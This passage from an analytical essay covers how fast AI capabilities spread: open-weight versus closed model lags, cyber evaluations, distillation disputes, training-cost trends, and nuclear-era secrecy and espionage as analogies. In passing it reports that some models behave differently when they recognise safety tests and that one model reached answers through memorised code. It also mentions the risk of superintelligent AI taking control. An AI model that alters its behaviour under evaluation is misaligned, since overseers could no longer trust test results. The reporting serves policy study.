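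Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge as well as instructions, so governments can screen purchases and control access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether the instructions came from an AI, a textbook or a website. The reply is strong as long as the physical steps remain difficult, but Nielsen worries that better technology will make them easy.

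Toner limits her argument for this approach to misuse, and is much less hopeful about adapting to machines that are smarter than people and might take control themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative, but admit that releasing open-weight models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend cautiously promoting such models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

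### What one more model adds

Defenders of open-weight models also say that critics should compare each release with what attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call the risk that a release adds its marginal risk. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, releasing it probably adds little danger, however alarming the instructions are.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the steps in Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst has to specify who might do what with the model, then describe the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of how much the release would add to the risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions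 and uncertainties. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed earlier research in this way, they found too little evidence to show whether the marginal risk was large or small for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

Comparing each model with the last can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each of ten releases raises the number of people able to carry out a certain attack by 10 per cent. No single release looks very important, but together they multiply the number by about 2.6. Shevlane and Dafoe had tried to avoid this problem by telling researchers to ignore the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want everyone in their field to make.

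*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the idea of marginal risk but says that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm a model will do. Users can later train away its safeguards, and some models now behave differently when they recognise a safety test. The framework recommends the most thorough checks for open-weight models that outperform the best closed ones, and specific triggers for re-evaluating a model. Defenders could learn from a later evaluation that they need to hurry, but the model would already be on other people's computers.

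## How fast AI capabilities spread

How long defenders have to prepare and how much a laboratory's lead is worth both depend on the lag. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months.

### From the best closed model to the best open one

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. They compared models using the institute's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag was the time between the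 two dates.

The scores are uncertain, so they were recalculated many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. Requiring the open-weight model's main score to be higher raised the average lag to six months.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a typical case. It came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

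The newest measurement is from December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It counts how many days each open-weight model is behind the first public closed model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

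These figures don't show how much better the leading model is. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Because progress had sped up, a lag of a few months meant a larger gap in ability than before, as the lead formula implies.

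The estimated gap between Chinese and American models can shrink from months to weeks depending on the choice of tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites when it launched in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. Raschka's method gives a gap of 95 days.

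Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because private testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and those companies may run them badly.

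Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one fixed set of benchmarks can't fairly rank models released over several years, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old test that every new model nearly aces would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

A closed laboratory's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI matched Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, and by early February Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved slightly ahead of it. An organisation that wanted to be the only one with a capability would therefore have kept that position for only weeks. The longer lags measure the time until anyone could download a similar model.

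### The lag on cyber tasks

A model that is good at building websites may still be poor at breaking into networks, so dangerous capabilities need to be measured separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. In it, two Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

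AISI first gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suitable for novices and others for people with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI then tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as a closed model nearly seven months older.

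In tests of models from 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But AISI warned against applying the result beyond cyber tasks. It also said open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

Later evidence suggests that open-weight models haven't caught up quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research had put the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's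 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Measurement | What it compares | Period or date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo | 3 December | 177 days |
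| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | October | 6 to 7 months |

A model half a year behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's research, describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but not yet sent them to users, so even browsers that update automatically were exposed for a time.

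Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the objectives at $2 to $3 an attempt, while OpenAI's restricted model completed 81 per cent at $17 to $46. An attacker with a fixed budget might prefer the weaker model and try several times.

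### The reproduction of GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 spread, in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, a series for the think tank Rethink Priorities. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Cottier looked for later models of the same general type that took a similar amount of computing to train.

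DeepMind was the first to catch up. It finished training Gopher, a more capable model, about seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but told nobody outside the company for another year. Meta, which set out to copy GPT-3, released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and researchers could request its weights. Two months later, a collaboration of about 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, which anyone could download. GPT-3's exclusivity therefore lasted about seven months if measured to the first rival, or a little over two years if measured to the first comparable model that anyone could download.

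Cottier concluded that the main obstacle had been getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the right engineering skills. BLOOM's developers got their computing power from a French public supercomputer. Meta had the chips, but its engineers also needed to know how to deal with hardware failures, which they couldn't have learned from OpenAI's paper. Meta's records show that training OPT-175B took about two months on 992 chips, and that hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times.

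Copies of later models arrived sooner. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, found that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, matched GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a capable open-weight one, R1, four months later. Three cases don't establish a trend, but they suggest that GPT-3's two years are a poor guide to how fast capabilities spread now.

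Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the closed model it matched. This is compatible with GPT-4's ability having stayed exclusive for over a year, because Llama was well beyond GPT-4 when it arrived. The longer figure is the relevant one for a laboratory that wants to know how long it will keep a particular capability.

### Publication and imitation

A rival can adopt a published idea in its next training run. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Its demonstration model, Chinchilla, outperformed its earlier model Gopher using about the same amount of computing, with a quarter as many weights and over four times as much training text. Anyone who read the paper could apply the lesson without DeepMind's code, data or weights.

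Laboratories have since become more careful about what they publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. This may have helped prolong GPT-4's lead, though a rival would also have needed a great many chips to catch up.

Developers can imitate a capability without a published method. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it said that the model improved with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, and with more time to think before answering. It hid most of the model's reasoning, but other laboratories now knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. Bostrom called this kind of risk an idea hazard. DeepSeek then published its own method along with the weights of its R1 model, so later developers didn't have to rediscover the method.

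Outsiders cannot tell how much of DeepSeek's speed came from the hint without the company's internal records from late 2024. Its researchers might already have been working on similar ideas, and OpenAI suspected them of training on its models' answers.

### Distillation

A developer that distils a rival's model trains its own on the rival model's good answers, so the new model doesn't have to learn by trial and error what a good solution looks like.

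In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a medium-sized open-weight model. The researchers trained one copy with reinforcement learning, and it solved 47 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition. They trained another on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with R1, and it solved 72.6 per cent. That is a very small dataset by the standards of AI training. But the researchers thought that advancing beyond existing models would still require stronger starting models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

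Distillation can seem to copy more of a model's ability than it does. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the small models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge, except on tasks similar to their training examples.

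The American accusations became much more specific in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Later that month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

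The White House made a similar accusation in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. It hardened its position in July, less than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, hinting at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that within days 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. OpenAI signed it, although it had made one of the distillation accusations.

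Chinese officials rejected the government's claims as groundless. DeepSeek had said in 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, R1 learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, as will any model trained on recent web pages.

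The public evidence is incomplete. Anthropic published totals and described what each company seemed to want, but it didn't release the records outsiders would need to check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is also the only party that can see the traffic, and its claims are detailed enough that it would be embarrassed if they turned out to be false. The fact that a Chinese model has called itself Claude or ChatGPT, which outsiders sometimes cite, proves little because the internet is full of conversations with both.

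Even if the counts are all correct, they don't measure how much the Chinese models gained. If each answer averaged 1,000 word-pieces, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion word-pieces. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. The answers couldn't have replaced that basic training, but they could have made a large difference in the final stages, where R1's 800,000 examples had a strong effect.

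It is also unclear which laws distillation breaks. RedMonk notes that the companies complain about breaches of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights.

Distillation might explain why the lags are uneven. A rival can collect few examples of attacks from a closed model that refuses to write them, so a model distilled from it could nearly match it on ordinary programming but remain weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results. But cyber tasks also tend to be long, and weaker models find long tasks hard for other reasons.

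### The falling cost of training

A follower can also wait for training to get cheaper, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same performance will cost $100 million ÷ 3³, or about $3.7 million, after three years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will cost $100 million ÷ 6³, or less than $0.5 million.

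| Yearly improvement in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | $56 million | $31 million | $17 million |
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million |

All three rates are plausible. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Chips have also become cheaper, with the computing power a dollar buys doubling roughly every two to two and a half years.

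The rate of progress may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) retested many of the improvements and found that the largest gains came from methods that help big models far more than small ones, and that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. If this is right, an organisation with little money training a small model can't count on the yearly savings that a large company gets.

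OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a better model, and put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. On this rough comparison, the cost of training a model at least as good as GPT-4 fell about fivefold per year. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, so an organisation would need more than $5.6 million to repeat its work. OpenAI's figure may include some of those costs, in which case the two are not directly comparable.

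Efficiency alone doesn't explain how quickly the leading Chinese companies have followed. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Even a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency would have cut the computing needed by only a little more than half in that time. Distillation, imitation and tuning to public tests could all explain the rest of the reduction. So could an error in Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used for GPT-5, which it calls speculative.

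### Who gains from better efficiency

Cheaper training may not favour small organisations, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better efficiency lets more people afford a given capability (the access effect), but it also lets everyone, including the leader, get a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

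A large company might spend $1 billion on each training run while a small organisation spends $10 million. If efficiency triples every year, the small organisation will match the large company's present model in about 4.2 years, or in about 2.6 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year. But the company will have had the same improvements by then, so its newest run will still use 100 times as much effective computing as the small organisation's.

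Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the largest spenders would usually find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these capabilities would later become widely available. Governments should therefore watch the largest spenders for early warnings and use the time before the capabilities spread to prepare, much as Toner suggests with her adaptation buffer.

The leader's advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Once a cheap model can read handwriting almost perfectly, a better one adds little. In a contest between attackers and defenders, however, a slight advantage may matter a great deal, and performance may have no visible ceiling.

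The performance effect also depends on everyone learning about each improvement. If a leader keeps its methods secret, it can pull further ahead until others rediscover them. If its methods leak to rivals that spend much more, those rivals can get more out of the discoveries than the leader can. A small organisation that invents a cheaper way to train AI therefore has a strong reason to keep it secret.

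The companies that lag by only four months have thousands of chips and large research staffs, so the lag does not show how long a small organisation would need to catch up. Everyone else benefits because some of those companies then release their model weights for free.

### What a benchmark lag misses

All of these measurements begin when a developer releases a model, but the developer may have had it for months. If companies wait three to nine months before release, as Kokotajlo guessed, and an open-weight model catches up four months after release, the leader has had the capability for seven to 13 months by then. Chinese developers may also be holding models back. RedMonk finds that companies now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

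A test score is also a poor guide to whether a model can be trusted with a long task. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 32-step attack in about 19 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 72 per cent. Two models with similar scores on short questions can therefore have very different success rates on long tasks, which may be one reason why AISI found a larger gap in its simulated network than on its short tasks.

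Models also owe some of their successes in security tests to code they remember from training. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. A separate test required GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. The model might therefore do worse on a company's private software. But Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the gap between open and closed models isn't necessarily wider than it looks.

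For many purposes, a model only has to be good enough. RedMonk says closed models reached that point in November 2025, when new versions from Anthropic and OpenAI were far more useful than their predecessors. It thinks open-weight models got there in April 2026, or July at the latest. Criminals also have such thresholds, and an open-weight model that meets them remains just as useful to them when a better closed model exists.

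Anyone who gets a copy of the weights still needs chips to run the model. A two-terabyte model needs at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. RedMonk considers Kimi K3 too large for people to run on their own machines. Smaller models reduce this hardware barrier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

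A group planning a cyberattack may need only a few copies of a model, and it can rent the chips to run them. A company serving a million people at once would need 10,000 copies and at least 110,000 chips, if each copy could handle 100 people. A laboratory can therefore lose exclusive control of a dangerous capability long before any competitor can take over its business.

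## Whether ideas and model weights can be kept secret

A laboratory can't stop its rivals from making the same discoveries, but it can try not to help them. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep secret their findings on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, because they feared it would lead to a bomb. They couldn't pay colleagues to stay quiet or punish those who talked. Within a few years governments were using soldiers and the threat of prison to protect the same research, but Soviet spies still got much of it.

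### The physicists' agreement

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. As the historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he was then considering. They also suspected he had taken out the patent to make money.

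Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a rival group in Paris. He said physicists in New York might agree to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

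Szilard had just persuaded Fermi to delay the Columbia group's papers on the same result. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released, which would help show whether a chain reaction was possible.

He and his friends then worked out a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its work, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan would succeed. The French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

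Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues wanted money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they might not get it if somebody else published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American press release also made it look as if the Washington group had already announced their discovery.

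In April they cabled that they would publish, and their estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on the 22nd. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which soon began supporting research. A commenter who answered Richard in 2009 credited Szilard with keeping the chain reaction secret, but on this occasion he failed to prevent publication.

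Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. He withheld a paper of his own and persuaded others to do the same. In June another American group published a discovery without realising that it might help someone build a bomb, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Papers it held back would be published later with their original dates, so that their authors still got credit. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government help.

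The delay probably mattered. Fermi had found that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor, but he reluctantly kept his measurement secret. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly, so they gave up on it and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But secrecy helped this much only because the Germans made a mistake, and they would have learned the same thing by measuring more carefully.

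### A clue in the journals

A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject may reveal that it has found something, even if nobody can tell what. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books.

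Flerov's letter may not have made much difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* notes that Soviet spies had also warned of British and American work on a bomb shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Americans could have hidden the gap in the journals better, for instance by continuing to publish harmless results, but the Soviet government would still have known about the bomb work from its spies.

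### Why one group is enough

Suppose 20 groups independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. If each group had only a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does would still be 18 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can happen even if every group wants only what is best for everyone. In the paper's model, each group estimates, with some random error, whether an action would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each group has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

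For example, the action might do one unit of harm, while the groups' estimates are typically wrong by about one unit in either direction. Each group then has a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake, and with four groups the chance that at least one acts is about half. The average of their estimates may be accurate, but the most optimistic group decides what happens. The reverse happens when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, because the most pessimistic group can block it.

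The physicists of 1939 were in a worse position than the groups in the model, because they also wanted credit and funding. The French were more willing to publish because they expected others to, and after they refused to wait, the Columbia physicists released their papers too. Szilard's plan helped with the problem of credit by protecting the date of each discovery. He later suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves.

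Breit's committee removed the problem within the United States by making one decision for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues recommend arrangements of this kind, such as a vote among the groups that could act. Their example is from 1974, when American microbiologists stopped certain experiments on recombining DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at a conference the following February.

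Groups that can't talk to each other can still be more cautious. Before publishing, a group can consider what it would mean if everyone else with the same result had stayed silent, since the others may have seen a danger that it missed. In one version of the model, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever the expected benefit is positive, but each of four groups should go ahead only if its own estimate of the benefit is at least one unit above zero.

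One objection is that people who act alone are sometimes right. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, yet many people are glad that he exposed what the American government knew about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include the public, and that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. A rule against acting alone could still discourage an employee from revealing the kind of secret AI project that Kokotajlo fears. It seems safer to apply the rule to revealing technical methods than to revealing evidence that an organisation is hiding a danger.

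### What Soviet spies took

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, gives a similar count from Yakov Terletsky, a Soviet physicist who saw the reports in the secret police's safes after the war. Most of the reports were American and some were British. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, mentioned one new batch of about 3,000 pages.

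Two of the spies separately passed on the design of a bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that the Americans weren't trying to mislead them. Others provided reports on how to produce the bomb's fuel, plans of the plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and data on a Canadian reactor. One handed over a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies, but an unusual number of those spies were senior. Most acted from political conviction. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, had fled Germany because the Nazis were hunting him as a communist. Ted Hall, who approached the Soviet Union at 19, said he wanted to stop the Americans from blackmailing it after the war. Money was a weaker motive, because spies risked decades in prison or execution. Soviet intelligence sometimes paid its volunteers anyway, which made it harder for them to stop or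 confess.

The army couldn't easily exclude such people, because the project needed the best scientists, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. The army also shared the job of catching spies with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the two distrusted each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried a great deal that Congress would discover its cost and cut its funding. He later said that his security staff had mainly tried to prevent careless talk rather than find disloyal employees.

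No foreign government has as many admirers among AI researchers as the Soviet Union had among physicists. But stealing from an AI company usually carries a lighter penalty than stealing military secrets, so *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more as a motive than it did in nuclear espionage. It also lists nationalism and the belief, common among programmers, that software should be open to everyone as possible motives.

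Stricter vetting might keep out some thieves, but it could also drive away honest researchers. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations of spying. He later built missiles for China. A company that rejects good researchers because of their nationality might likewise strengthen its competitors and still fail to catch the actual thieves.

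### What the Smyth Report gave away

In August 1945, within days of dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, the American government published an account by the physicist Henry Smyth of how it had made them. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy needed to know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviet Union could find out most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to show tens of thousands of former employees, and the journalists pressing them for information, exactly what the employees were allowed to discuss.

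Groves thought the report was safe because it left out the most advanced technical details. His critics thought the general outline was also valuable, since it would show other countries which methods were worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the report as a list of problems to solve and as an introduction to nuclear engineering for thousands of new workers. Stolen documents supplied some of the details the report left out.

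The second American edition left out a sentence about a problem with reactors, but the Russian translation included it. The Soviet translators had evidently compared the two American editions, so the deletion may have drawn their attention to what somebody wanted to hide.

An organisation can lose a secret and go on planning as though it still had it. Neither Groves nor his critics yet knew how much the spies had taken, so they were arguing about how to protect information, some of which the Soviet Union already had. American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decoding Soviet messages. They also identified Hall, but couldn't use the evidence in court without revealing that they had read the messages, and the public didn't learn about him until 1995.

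### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, using a copy of an American design. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet project, estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which would mean the spying saved two or three years. Gordin is less sure that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty.

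Holloway's estimate is more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is still a historian's judgement about something that didn't happen. Two years could have mattered a great deal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin was more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he had the bomb and thought it would deter the Americans.

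The spies would have saved more time if Soviet leaders had paid attention sooner. Kurchatov also had to hide the source of his information, even from his own scientists. He suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars, and his colleagues investigated them independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). This protected the spies but meant repeating work the Americans had already done.

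Stolen work can also contain the original mistakes. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which helped start Soviet research on one, but the main idea didn't work. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists were still trying to make it work in early 1954, about three years after the Americans had found a better approach. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb used a design that Soviet scientists had developed themselves. A rival that steals a laboratory's research plans may similarly waste months on a method that the laboratory later abandons.

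### Skill that documents leave out

Even good documents don't contain everything a rival needs. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They think that if all the designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. A country that wanted one later would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

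The physicists who started the Manhattan Project underestimated how much technical skill it would require. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists hadn't expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in The Independent that technical skill was as important as knowing the physics.

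The Soviet atomic bomb project fits fairly well with the argument that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as documents. The project had thousands of stolen pages, a published guide and the resources of a dictatorship, but it still needed four years after the war. Holloway thought the documents were useful only because the Soviet Union already had excellent physicists, chemists and engineers. They acquired the missing skills through practice, so the need for tacit knowledge delayed the project but did not prevent its success.

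The need for skilled researchers offers much less protection for an AI model that already exists, because someone who steals the weights can use the model without knowing how to build it. The thief would still need such researchers to train a better model, so a laboratory with a strong team might survive a theft commercially but lose control over how people use the stolen model.

### How long a group can keep a secret

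If fifty people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, the probability that it stays secret for five years is 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent. If only ten people know it and they need to keep it for two years, the probability is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. Yudkowsky's nine people in a basement would have a 64 per cent chance of keeping it for five years.

In general, the chance that a secret survives is (1 − p)^(n × t), where p is the yearly chance that one person leaks, n is the number of people and t is the number of years. Halving the number of people helps as much as halving the time. If p is 1 per cent, the secret has an even chance of surviving 69 person-years, or just under 17 months for a group of 50.

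| People who know | Years | Chance of survival if p is 1% | Chance of survival if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 5 | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2 | Almost zero | 14% |

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. A group of close friends might leak far less often, and a company that has just dismissed half its staff might leak far more. The Manhattan Project is a rough comparison. If 1,000 of its people had known everything important, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of being a spy, there would have been a 37 per cent chance that none of them was. But historians can count only the spies they know about, and most of the project's employees didn't know what they were building.

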